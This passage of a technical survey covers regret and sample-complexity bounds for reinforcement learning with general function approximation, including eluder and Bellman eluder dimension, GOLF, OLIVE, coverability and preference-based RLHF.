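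Ayoub and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states in which a current pushes the learner away from the largest reward. With optimism, value targets led to lower regret than estimating transition frequencies, and after 100,000 episodes the competing methods had barely found a good policy. When the learner explored by taking occasional random actions instead, value targets did worse than frequencies. DeepMind's MuZero also trains its model on values and plays Go and chess very well without optimistic exploration. Environments like RiverSwim may therefore be unusually demanding.

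*Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) also uses value targets, bounding the regret of posterior sampling through the error in the predicted next value.

### Learning values without a model

Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, needed no model class. Their learner has a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions and, before episode $k$, works backwards from the last step, starting with $V_{H+1}^k=0$. At each step $h$ it

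1. labels every past transition, from $(x,a)$ to $x'$ with reward $r$, with $r+V_{h+1}^k(x')$;
2. finds the function $f_h^k$ in $\mathcal F$ that fits these labels best by least squares;
3. computes a bonus $b_h^k(x,a)$, the width at $(x,a)$ of the set of functions close to $f_h^k$ on past data;
4. sets $Q_h^k=\min\{f_h^k+b_h^k,\,H\}$ and takes $V_h^k(x)$ to be its maximum over actions.

The learner then plays the action with the highest $Q_h^k$ at each step of the episode. The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, and the regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the learner's path, plus a term for noise.

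The labels here all use the latest value function, unlike in value-targeted regression, and that function depends on the data. The standard remedy is to prove the regression guarantee for every function that $V_{h+1}^k$ could be. The radius $\beta$ then grows with the logarithm of the number of such functions. But the bonus depends on all past data, up to $HK$ points, so this logarithm could be as large as the number of steps, which would make the bound useless.

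Wang and colleagues solved this by computing the bonus from a small sample of the data. The sensitivity of a data point $z$ is the largest share of the total squared difference between two functions that $z$ alone can account for:

$$\max_{f,g\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{(f(z)-g(z))^2}{\sum_{z'}(f(z')-g(z'))^2},$$

where the maximum leaves out pairs that almost agree on all the data. The algorithm keeps each point with a probability proportional to its sensitivity and gives rarely kept points a larger weight. If a million data points are identical, each has a sensitivity of at most one in a million, so the sample needs only a small fraction of them. The weighted sample preserves the squared distance between every two functions up to a constant factor and a small added error, so the bonus hardly changes.

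The eluder dimension limits how many points the sample needs. We can group the points by the size of the difference at each one, then sort each group into bins, placing each point in the first bin whose points it is independent of. A point in bin $j$ depends on each of the $j-1$ bins before it. Two functions that differ at this point must therefore also differ about as much somewhere in each of those bins, so its sensitivity is below about $2/j$. No bin holds more than $d_E$ points, so the sensitivities in a group sum to at most about $2d_E(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots)$, and the total over all groups is of order $d_E$ up to logarithms. The number of distinct points in the sample is therefore of order $d_E\log N$.

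After rounding each of these points to one of $N'$ representative state–action pairs, the logarithm of the number of possible bonuses is of order $d_E\log N\log N'$. This gives $\beta$ of order $H^2d_E\log N\log N'$, and the counting lemma contributes another factor of $d_E$ when it adds up the bonuses. The regret is of order

$$\sqrt{d_E\cdot\beta\cdot HK}\;=\;d_E\sqrt{H^3\,\log N\,\log N'\;K}.$$

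The dependence on eluder dimension grows from $\sqrt{d_E}$ in the bandit bound to $d_E$ here. One factor of $\sqrt{d_E}$ still comes from exploration, and the other comes from keeping the bonus simple.

### What the closure assumption rules out

Wang and colleagues assume that for every function $V$ from states to numbers between 0 and $H$, the function $r(x,a)+\mathbb E[V(x')]$ belongs to $\mathcal F$. Bellman completeness requires this only when $V$ comes from a function in the class. The proof needs more because the labels include the bonus, and $f+b$ is generally not in $\mathcal F$. (GOLF, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues introduced with the Bellman eluder dimension, adds no bonus and needs only completeness.)

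The assumption is very restrictive when combined with a small eluder dimension, although one might hope that a large neural network satisfies it approximately. If taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and $n$ different states can be reached this way, then $\mathcal F$ must contain functions whose values vary independently at $n$ state–action pairs, because $V$ can take any values at those $n$ states. The eluder dimension of $\mathcal F$ is then at least $n$ at every scale below $H$. For deterministic processes, the regret bound is therefore never better than one that depends on the number of reachable states.

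With random transitions and finitely many states, the same reasoning shows that the eluder dimension at fine scales is at least the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities. This rank is small in Wang and colleagues' main example, the linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Conversely, any finite process with a low-rank matrix is linear in some set of features, though the learner may not know them. Their theorem can therefore also cover problems where the features are unknown, but hardly the general nonlinear problems that their paper's title suggests.

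A model class can avoid this problem. If the learner knows that one of two deterministic models is correct, the class used in value-targeted regression contains two functions and, however many states there are, its eluder dimension is at most 1.

### Replacing the bonus with noise

Computing the width of a confidence set means solving a constrained optimisation problem for every state and action, which is hard for most nonlinear classes. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues, 2021) replaces the width-based bonus with repeated noisy fits. The learner adds independent Gaussian noise to the past rewards, fits a function, repeats this $M$ times and takes the highest of the $M$ predictions at each state and action.

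The method assumes that, for the function class used, there is a fixed probability that a noisy fit exceeds the noiseless one by at least the width of the confidence set. For linear functions and suitable noise, this probability is 16%, so the chance that none of 40 fits is high enough at a given point is about 0.1%. Ishfaq and colleagues do not show that the assumption holds for neural networks.

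The maximum of $M$ functions in the class is simple enough that the algorithm needs no subsampling, and the regret contains only $\sqrt{d_E}$. But the bound also depends on the noise level $\sigma$, which has to be of order $H\sqrt d$ in the linear case, and this brings the regret back to order $d^{3/2}$. For general classes, $M$ also grows with the logarithm of the number of states and actions. In experiments on a 12-state RiverSwim, noisy fits did about as well as explicit bonuses with both methods tuned.

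### Weighting data by its noise

The radius $\beta$ contains a factor of $H^2$ because the value of the next state could vary by as much as $H$. It cannot do so at every step, however. With deterministic rewards, a policy's total reward in an episode has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r_h\Big)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(V_{h+1}^\pi(x_{h+1})\,\big|\,x_h,a_h\big)\big].$$

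The total lies between 0 and $H$, so the left side is at most $H^2/4$. The average variance per step is therefore at most of order $H$, not $H^2$.

A learner can exploit this by dividing each squared error in the regression by the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of that label, so that precise labels count for more. If it knew the variances, the radius would be of order $\log N$ with no factor of $H$, and the eluder argument would bound the sum of $w_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ by order $d_E\log N$, where $w_t$ is the width at step $t$. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

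$$\sum_t w_t\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t\frac{w_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{H^2K}\,\sqrt{d_E\log N},$$

which is smaller than the unweighted bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. In practice the learner has to estimate the variances along with the values, and most of the technical work goes into that.

For mixtures of $d$ known models, Zhou and co-authors achieved this rate, $dH\sqrt K$, in 2021 and proved a matching lower bound. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang extended variance weighting to general value classes in 2023 with the VOQL algorithm. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also aims to limit how often the learner changes its policy, which matters when every new policy needs a safety review or a new deployment.

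### Counting the bad episodes at every accuracy

Regret of order $\sqrt K$ allows the learner to play a terrible policy infinitely often, if it does so more and more rarely. A PAC bound limits the number of episodes with a loss above one chosen $\varepsilon$, but allows infinitely many episodes with losses just below it. A uniform-PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes with a loss above $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, which implies that the policies' values converge to the optimal value.

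Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, proved such a guarantee for value-targeted regression. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes with a loss above $\varepsilon$ is, for every $\varepsilon>0$, at most of order

$$\frac{H^3\,d_K\,d_E}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. The ordinary algorithm does not have this property, because its radius $\beta$ keeps growing slowly with the number of episodes, and the counting lemma's limit on uncertain steps grows with it. Wu and colleagues sort the data into levels by width and keep a separate confidence set for each level. Only a limited number of points can ever enter a given level, so its radius stops growing.

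### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In the linear column, $d$ is the number of known models in a mixture for model-based methods and the number of features for value-based methods.

| method | main assumption | dimension | regret, general class | regret, linear case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and Van Roy | true process drawn from a known prior, smooth future values | eluder dimension of next-state predictions | $L\sigma\sqrt{d_Kd_EHK}$ | depends on $L$ |
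| Ayoub and colleagues | true model in the class | eluder dimension of next-value predictions | $\sqrt{H^3d_E\log N\,K}$ | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | true model in the class | eluder dimension of next-value predictions | $\sqrt{H^3d_Kd_EK}$ | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ |
| Zhou and co-authors | mixture of known models | number of models | – | $dH\sqrt K$ |
| Wang and colleagues | closure for every $V$ | eluder dimension of Q-functions | $d_E\sqrt{H^3\log N\log N'K}$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{H^3K}$ |
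| Ishfaq and colleagues | closure for every $V$, noisy fits high enough | eluder dimension near the true target | $(H+\sigma)H\sqrt{d_E\log N\,K}$ | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ |

Ishfaq and colleagues let the transitions differ from step to step, which multiplies the number of unknowns by $H$ and accounts for their extra factor of $\sqrt H$. In the linear case, the general formula would give $d^2$, but Wang and colleagues obtain $d^{3/2}$ by using a sharper bound on the sample size that is specific to linear functions.

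The best rate in the table, $dH\sqrt K$, matches the lower bound for mixtures of known models, so it is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

### When the class is slightly wrong

All these results assume that the class contains the right functions exactly. Suppose instead that some function in the class comes within $\zeta$ of each target at every state and action. Over $HK$ steps, the squared error of this best approximation can add up to $HK\zeta^2$, so the learner has to enlarge $\beta$ by that amount to keep the approximation in its confidence set. The sum of the widths then grows by about

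$$\sqrt{d_E\cdot HK\zeta^2\cdot HK}\;=\;\sqrt{d_E}\,\zeta\,HK.$$

This loss is proportional to $K$, so more data never removes it, and it is larger than the approximation error by a factor of $\sqrt{d_E}$.

The original analysis by Wang and colleagues enlarges $\beta$ by order $\zeta H\cdot HK$. This adds regret of order $\sqrt{d_EH\zeta}\,HK$, which shrinks only in proportion to the square root of $\zeta$. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) reduces the added regret to $\sqrt{d_EH^3}\,\zeta K$ for the value-based method and $\sqrt{d_E}\,H\zeta K$ for the model-based one. For $d_E=25$, $H=20$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the older bound allows a permanent loss of about 14 per episode, out of a possible 20, while the newer bounds allow about 0.45 and 0.1 respectively.

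Li and Yang also relaxed the requirement that the approximation be good everywhere. They require only that the error and its powers up to the fourth be small on average over the states and actions that each policy visits. With $\zeta=0.1$, for example, an error of 1 is acceptable at states that no policy reaches more than once in 10,000 steps. Some policy-based methods already worked despite such local errors, but they need about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples for accuracy $\varepsilon$, while Li and Yang's method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

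The learner does not need to know $\zeta$. It can guess $\zeta=1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\dots$ in turn and run the algorithm for $1/\zeta^2$ episodes with each guess. When the average reward changes by more than a fixed multiple of the current guess, the guess is probably too small. The learner then returns to the last policy that passed this test and keeps it. Its regret is of the same order as if it had known $\zeta$ in advance.

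These guarantees require a good approximation of the target $r+\mathbb E[V(x')]$ for every relevant $V$, not just of $Q^\star$. Li and Yang cite a result by Du and co-authors that when only $Q^\star$ is approximately linear, even a small approximation error can make the number of samples needed grow exponentially.

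## What does Bellman eluder dimension add?

The value-based bounds so far use the eluder dimension of the Q-functions, which describes how hard it is to determine every candidate's value at every state and action. A learner can act well without knowing all of these values, because the formula for its loss in an episode contains only one-step errors, averaged over the states and actions that its own policy visits. Jin and colleagues based the Bellman eluder dimension on that formula. It measures the class of errors instead of the class of values, and it averages the errors over the distributions that policies produce instead of checking them at single points.

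### From points to distributions

The Bellman error of a candidate $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ at step $h$ is the function $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$. It is the difference between the value $f$ assigns at step $h$ and the reward plus the value $f$ assigns one step later. It is zero everywhere for $Q^\star$.

Let $\mathcal G$ be a class of functions and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n,\nu$ distributions over their inputs. Then $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of the others if some $g\in\mathcal G$ satisfies

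$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[g]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|\mathbb E_\nu[g]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

The distributional eluder dimension $\dim_{DE}(\mathcal G,\mathcal D,\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence from a family $\mathcal D$ of distributions in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, each distribution is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it. If $\mathcal D$ consists of point masses, which put all their weight on one point, and $\mathcal G$ consists of all differences between functions in $\mathcal F$, this is the ordinary eluder dimension of $\mathcal F$. The Bellman eluder dimension applies the definition to Bellman errors and takes the worst step:

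$$\dim_{BE}(\mathcal F,\mathcal D,\varepsilon)=\max_h\ \dim_{DE}\big(\{f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}:f\in\mathcal F\},\ \mathcal D_h,\ \varepsilon\big).$$

Jin and colleagues use two families of distributions over state–action pairs. One contains the distributions that the greedy policies of functions in $\mathcal F$ produce, and the other contains the point masses. Unlike VC, Littlestone and eluder dimension, Bellman eluder dimension depends on the environment. With either family it depends on the Bellman operator, and with the first it also depends on which states the policies reach.

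Averages help most when observations never repeat. Suppose a robot is always in one of five rooms and sees a random camera image of the room. If the class can assign any values to the images, its eluder dimension is unbounded. But the average of any function of the image at step $h$ is the sum of its averages in the five rooms, each weighted by the probability that the robot is in that room. The averages are therefore linear in these five probabilities, and the Bellman eluder dimension is of order $5\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

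However, the Bellman error also depends on the action. In the definition above, called Q-type, the action comes from the policy that produced the data. That policy can depend on the image in a complicated way, and then the five probabilities no longer determine the average. In the V-type definition, the action at step $h$ comes from the candidate $f$'s own policy $\pi_f$, so the error $(f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1})(x,\pi_f(x))$ depends only on the image. The V-type dimension for the five rooms stays of order $5\log(1/\varepsilon)$ whatever the class contains. But different candidates choose different actions, so the learner has to act at random at step $h$ to test them all, and the number of samples grows with the number of actions.

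### Bellman rank and the older conditions

Before Bellman eluder dimension, the broadest condition for learning with a value class, apart from low eluder dimension, was low Bellman rank. Jiang and co-authors introduced it, in the V-type form, in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016). Each step $h$ has a table of average Bellman errors, with a row for each candidate $f$ whose error is measured and a column for each candidate $f'$ whose greedy policy produces the data. The Bellman rank is the smallest $d$ for which, at every step, each entry can be written as $\langle\phi_h(f),\psi_h(f')\rangle$, where both vectors have $d$ numbers.

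The five rooms have V-type rank at most 5. For linear functions of $d$ features under Bellman completeness, the Q-type rank is at most $d$, because the Bellman error of $f$ is linear in the features and $f'$ affects only their average. The V-type rank of the same problem can be arbitrarily large, because in the V-type version the features at the chosen action also depend on $f$.

Any problem with low Bellman rank also has low Bellman eluder dimension. The proof uses the determinant argument for linear functions, with $\psi_h(f')$ as the features. If the Bellman rank is $d$ and $\|\phi_h(f)\|\cdot\|\psi_h(f')\|\le\zeta$ for all candidates $f$ and $f'$, the Bellman eluder dimension on the policies' distributions is at most of order $1+d\log(1+\zeta/\varepsilon)$.

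The proof for low eluder dimension uses completeness, which means that $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ lies in $\mathcal F_h$. Every Bellman error is then a difference between two functions in $\mathcal F_h$, so any sequence of points that is independent for the errors is also independent for the differences. The Bellman eluder dimension on point masses is therefore at most the largest eluder dimension among the classes $\mathcal F_h$.

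Low Bellman eluder dimension also covers problems where both the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are high. Jin and colleagues prove this with a one-decision problem in which all rewards are zero. Their function class leaves out the true function and contains values above 1, but a slightly changed version fixes both problems. It has $m$ actions, and its class consists of the zero function, which is the true one, and $m$ wrong candidates, where candidate $i$ predicts 1 for action $i$ and ½ for every other action. Any two wrong candidates differ at only two actions, so the eluder dimension is at least $m-1$ at scales below ½, and the Bellman rank is $m$. But every wrong candidate is off by at least ½ at every action, so observing one reward rules them all out, and the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 4.

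With one decision, the point-mass version is the eluder dimension with the true reward function as the fixed reference, so disagreements among functions that are all badly wrong do not count. This dimension is still exponentially large for the ReLU class, because that class has an exponentially large star around the zero function, which could be the true reward function.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines a robust version of Bellman eluder dimension for learners whose policy must still work if the transitions later change within set limits. It obtains the same relations to eluder dimension and a robust Bellman rank.

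### GOLF

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is called GOLF, for "Global Optimism based on Local Fitting". It starts with all of $\mathcal F$ as its confidence set and does the following in episode $k$:

1. It chooses the function $f^k$ in the confidence set that predicts the highest value at the starting state.
2. It plays the greedy policy $\pi^k$ of $f^k$ for one episode.
3. It adds the transition from $(x_h,a_h)$ to $x_{h+1}$, with its reward, to the data for step $h$.
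4. It rebuilds the confidence set, keeping each $f\in\mathcal F$ that satisfies, at every step,

$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in\mathcal F_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta,$$

where $L_h(g,f_{h+1})$ is the sum of $\big(g(x,a)-r-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(x',a')\big)^2$ over the data for step $h$.

The comparison with the best fit $g$ removes the effect of randomness. Suppose $f_{h+1}$ gives the next state a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct prediction is ½, but its squared loss is still ¼ every time. A candidate that wrongly gives all next states the value ½ would have no loss at all. The best fit for each $f_{h+1}$ has the same unavoidable loss, so the difference reflects only the squared Bellman error. This works only if $\mathcal F_h$ contains $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$, which is why GOLF needs completeness. (A second, larger class can supply the fits $g$ instead.)

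If episodes have total reward between 0 and 1 and the class is realizable and complete, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le O\big(H\sqrt{d\,\beta\,K}\big),\qquad \beta=c\log\frac{N(1/K)\,KH}{\delta}.$$

Here $N$ is the covering number of $\mathcal F$, $c$ is a constant, and $d$ is the smaller of the Bellman eluder dimensions for the two families at scale $1/\sqrt K$.

The proof first shows that $f^k$ is optimistic. $Q^\star$ has no Bellman error, so with high probability it stays in the confidence set, and the prediction of $f^k$ at the starting state is then at least the true optimal value. The regret is then at most the sum, over episodes and steps, of the average Bellman error of $f^k$ under its own policy $\pi^k$.

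Next, $f^k$ has passed the test on data from all the earlier policies, which implies

$$\sum_{i<k}\mathbb E_{\pi^i}\big[(f_h^k-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}^k)^2\big]\le O(\beta).$$

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared average errors under the earlier policies also sum to $O(\beta)$. If the average error under $\pi^k$ is large, the distribution of $\pi^k$ is independent of most groups of earlier distributions. The bin argument, applied to distributions instead of actions, limits how often this can happen. It bounds the sum of the errors at one step by order $\sqrt{d\beta K}$, and summing over the $H$ steps gives the theorem.

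Because GOLF is optimistic only about the starting state, it adds no data-dependent bonus to its regression targets. Its regret bound for classes with eluder dimension $d_E$ therefore grows with $\sqrt{d_E}$, rather than with $d_E$ as in Wang and colleagues' bound. But GOLF mainly shows what is possible with few samples, since there is no known way to compute its optimistic step efficiently for a general class.

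### OLIVE

The 2016 paper on Bellman rank came with an algorithm called OLIVE, which works with average errors instead of squared ones. Over many episodes of one policy, the average of $f_h(x,a)-r-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(x',a')$ is an unbiased estimate of the average Bellman error. Nothing has to be subtracted, so OLIVE needs realizability but not completeness. It proceeds in phases:

1. It chooses the remaining candidate with the highest predicted value at the starting state and runs its greedy policy for a batch of episodes.
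2. If the estimated average errors of this candidate are small in total, it stops and returns the policy.
3. Otherwise it picks a step with a large error, runs the same policy for a longer batch, and discards every candidate whose average error at that step is not close to zero.

Jin and colleagues used Bellman eluder dimension to show why OLIVE stops. A candidate chosen in a later phase has survived all earlier eliminations, so it has small average Bellman errors under the policies that triggered them. If it triggers another elimination at the same step, it has a large error under its own policy. The policies' distributions therefore form an eluder sequence, so at most $d$ eliminations can occur at each step, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, and OLIVE stops within $dH+1$ phases.

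A surviving candidate's small errors could add up to a large one over $d$ eliminations, so the threshold for discarding candidates must be as small as $\varepsilon/(2H\sqrt d)$. Each phase then takes on the order of $H^2d\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The table gives the number of episodes needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the factor $\log N$ that all rows share.

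| method | needs completeness | dimension $d$ | episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF | yes | Q-type, either family | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| GOLF with one random action | yes | V-type, either family | $H^3dA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OLIVE | no | Q-type, policies' distributions | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OLIVE with one random action | no | V-type, policies' distributions | $H^3d^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

Jin and colleagues state the second row as $H^2dA/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, but each round takes $H$ episodes, one for each step at which the learner acts at random. For $d=H=10$, OLIVE's bound is 100 times that of GOLF. OLIVE also must be given $d$ to set its thresholds, and it has no guarantee of sublinear regret. However, OLIVE with a random action works in the five rooms for any finite class that contains $Q^\star$, even if the class is not complete.

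### Model classes

A learner with a class of models can turn each model into its optimal Q-function, but the Bellman errors of these functions may have no simple structure even when the models do. Take mixtures of $m$ known models $P_1,\dots,P_m$ with unknown weights $w^\star$ and known rewards. If candidate $f$ has weights $w_f$ and value function $V_f$, its Bellman error at $(x,a)$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^m\big(w_{f,j}-w^\star_j\big)\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim P_j(x,a)}\big[V_f(x')\big].$$

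The expected values on the right depend on $f$ as well as on the data, so the average error does not split into one vector for the candidate and another for the policy. Value-targeted regression instead tests every model on $V_{f'}$, the value function of the model used to choose the policy. Replacing $V_f$ with $V_{f'}$ makes the expression split, and it still equals the Bellman error when $f=f'$, the only case used in the regret formula.

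*Bilinear Classes* (2021), by Du and co-authors, generalises this idea into a framework that allows other losses in place of the Bellman error. It covers linear mixtures and the kernelised nonlinear regulator, in which the next state is an unknown linear function of known features plus noise. Jin and colleagues point out that neither framework contains the other. Bilinear classes measure complexity by a form of information gain, which requires a linear structure, so they do not cover some classes with low eluder dimension. For generalised linear functions with $d$ features, the Bellman eluder dimension is about $d$, while the corresponding quantity for bilinear classes is at least about $d^2$.

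Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. They choose a coupling function $G(g,f)$, which measures how wrong candidate $g$ looks on data from the policy of $f$. The functional eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence $f_1,\dots,f_n$ in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, each $f_t$ has a candidate $g$ with

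$$\sqrt{\sum_{i<t}G(g,f_i)^2}\le\varepsilon'\qquad\text{and}\qquad|G(g,f_t)|>\varepsilon'.$$

If $G(g,f)$ is the average Bellman error of $g$ under the policy of $f$, this dimension is the Bellman eluder dimension. If $G$ is the split expression for mixtures of $m$ models, the dimension is of order $m$, up to logarithms, and Chen and colleagues need about $m^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $m^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for bilinear classes. Under completeness, Bellman eluder dimension covers generalised linear functions because they have low eluder dimension, although Chen and colleagues list them among the problems it misses. They say their own framework leaves out at least two learnable problems, one of which is a deterministic process with linear $Q^\star$.

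### Coverability

GOLF can also succeed where the Bellman eluder dimension is huge. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the mere existence of good offline data makes a process easy to explore, even if the learner never sees such data. Let $d_h^\pi(x,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ visits $(x,a)$ at step $h$. The coverability of the process is

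$$C_{cov}=\inf_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \sup_{\pi,h,x,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(x,a)}{\mu_h(x,a)}=\max_h\sum_{x,a}\sup_\pi d_h^\pi(x,a).$$

The second expression adds up the highest probability with which any policy visits each pair. Since $C\mu_h$ must be at least as large as every $d_h^\pi$ and $\mu_h$ sums to 1, $C$ is at least this sum. Choosing $\mu_h$ proportional to $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi$ attains the bound, so the two expressions are equal. With two policies, the sum is 2 if they always visit different pairs and 1.1 if the second differs from the first in only one episode out of ten.

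Under completeness, Xie and colleagues proved that GOLF, without any change, has regret of order

$$H\sqrt{C_{cov}\,K\,\log(KH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\log K}.$$

Fix a step, let $\mu$ be the best covering distribution there, and let $D_k(x,a)$ be the expected number of visits to $(x,a)$ before episode $k$. Until $D_k(x,a)$ reaches $C_{cov}\,\mu(x,a)$, the pair is in a "burn-in" phase. The errors from all burn-in visits together add up to at most $2C_{cov}$. For the other visits, write $d_k$ for the visiting probabilities of $\pi^k$ and $\delta_k$ for the Bellman error of $f^k$. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

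$$\sum_k\sum_{x,a}d_k\,\delta_k\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{x,a}\frac{d_k^2}{D_k}}\;\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{x,a}D_k\,\delta_k^2}.$$

GOLF's test keeps the second factor at most order $\sqrt{\beta K}$. In the first factor, the sum of $d_k/D_k$ over episodes is of order $\log K$ for each pair. The remaining $d_k$ is at most $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi$, which sums to at most $C_{cov}$ over all pairs.

This proof uses squared errors, while Jin and colleagues' proof uses squared averages of the errors, a difference that matters when errors cancel. Xie and colleagues give the example of exogenous block processes, in which the learner controls a small hidden state while a much larger one, such as traffic seen by a camera, changes on its own. In these processes, coverability is at most the number of controllable states times the number of actions, but the Bellman eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large.

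In a small example, $n$ lamps are on or off at random and stay that way for the episode. The learner enters the left or right room, then collects a reward of ½ whichever room it chose. For each subset of the lamps, the class contains a function that predicts 1 for the left room and 0 for the right if an odd number of those lamps are on, and the reverse otherwise. The class also contains the true function and uses the same functions at both steps, which makes it complete.

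A policy that follows one of these predictions always enters the room with predicted reward 1, so the average error is ½. Under the policy for any other subset, the same prediction is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the average error is zero. All $2^n$ policies therefore form an eluder sequence at scales below ½, and OLIVE would have to discard the wrong functions one subset at a time. But their squared error is ¼ under every policy, so GOLF can reject them all after a number of episodes proportional to $n$, up to logarithms. For 20 lamps the dimension is at least 1,048,576, while the coverability is 2. (On point masses the dimension is only of order $n$. Adding, for each lamp pattern and room, a function that is wrong only there makes that version exponential too and leaves the coverability at 2.)

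To cover both kinds of problem, Xie and colleagues proposed the sequential extrapolation coefficient. It is the largest value, over all steps and all sequences of candidates and policies, of

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^k}[\delta_k]\big)^2}{\max\big\{1,\ \sum_{i<k}\mathbb E_{\pi^i}[\delta_k^2]\big\}},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the Bellman error of the $k$-th candidate. This resembles the squared eluder coefficient for bandits, but the numerator squares an average and the denominator averages squares. GOLF keeps the denominator below order $\beta$, so its regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{\mathrm{SEC}\cdot\beta K}$, with SEC for the coefficient. Up to logarithms, SEC is at most the coverability and at most the Bellman eluder dimension on the policies' distributions.

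A distribution that covers only the best policy is often enough for offline learning, but not for exploration. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, the best policy's distribution covers that policy perfectly, but the learner still has to search $2^H$ leaves. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?* (2023) studies an intermediate case where one distribution covers only part of the policy class, and extends the burn-in argument to it.

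Coverability also helps only if the learner has a suitable value class. In Li's combination lock, small coverability does not help a learner that has only a policy class. Such a learner's guarantees depend on the spanning capacity, which is the coverability in the worst-case process. Xie and colleagues left open whether a value class that is realizable but not complete would be enough.

### Preferences and hidden states

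In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learner sees only which of two outcomes a person prefers, not their rewards. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, assume that the probability of preferring one episode to another increases with the difference in total reward. In each round, their learner draws a Q-function from its posterior and compares the resulting greedy policy with the previous round's. They state a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$, where $\beta$ is proportional to $\kappa^2$ and $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the preference function.

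Here $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension of an enlarged class, which also contains averages over possible posteriors and must be complete. The main analysis treats the transitions as known. Feng and Fu acknowledge that enlarging a finite class can make the logarithm of its covering number grow in proportion to $K$, so that the bound is no longer sublinear. Another problem is $\kappa$, which depends on the slope. For the logistic function and total rewards up to $H$, it is about $e^H$, or 22,000 for $H=10$, although Feng and Fu give it as 2.

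The proof also has a gap. It assumes that comparisons can determine the value at each step, but comparisons of whole episodes reveal only differences in total reward. If every episode has a total reward of 1, no comparison can show whether the 1 came at the first step or the second.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, bound regret without using an eluder dimension. In their one-decision problem, preferences depend on $p$ features of each response through an unknown low-rank matrix, which allows someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They assume that the available responses cover all feature directions, to a degree $C_{min}$. The learner can then always play the equilibrium policy for its current estimate of the matrix, without deliberate exploration, and its regret is at most of order $\eta p^4(\log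 K)^2/C_{min}$, where $1/\eta$ is the strength of a regularising penalty in the objective.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* considers a learner that sees only signals of the state and faces an opponent who adapts to its last $m$ policies. The regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the best fixed policy. The bound assumes a low eluder dimension for the prediction errors of models, not for Bellman errors. Each point in the sequence is a whole policy, and each function gives a model's total prediction error, averaged over the episodes that the policy produces. These errors are absolute values, so they cannot cancel as errors do with the lamps.

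The dimension $d_E$ is the sum of one such dimension for the world and another for the opponent. If short runs of observations are enough to tell different models apart, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{H\beta\,d_E\,K}+mH\log K,$$

up to logarithms, where $\beta$ is the radius of the confidence set. The matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_EK}$ comes from a single construction, a bandit problem inside a two-step game. It rules out a better general dependence on $d_E$, but it does not make every class with a large $d_E$ hard to learn.

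## What decides the cost of competing with the best policy in a class?

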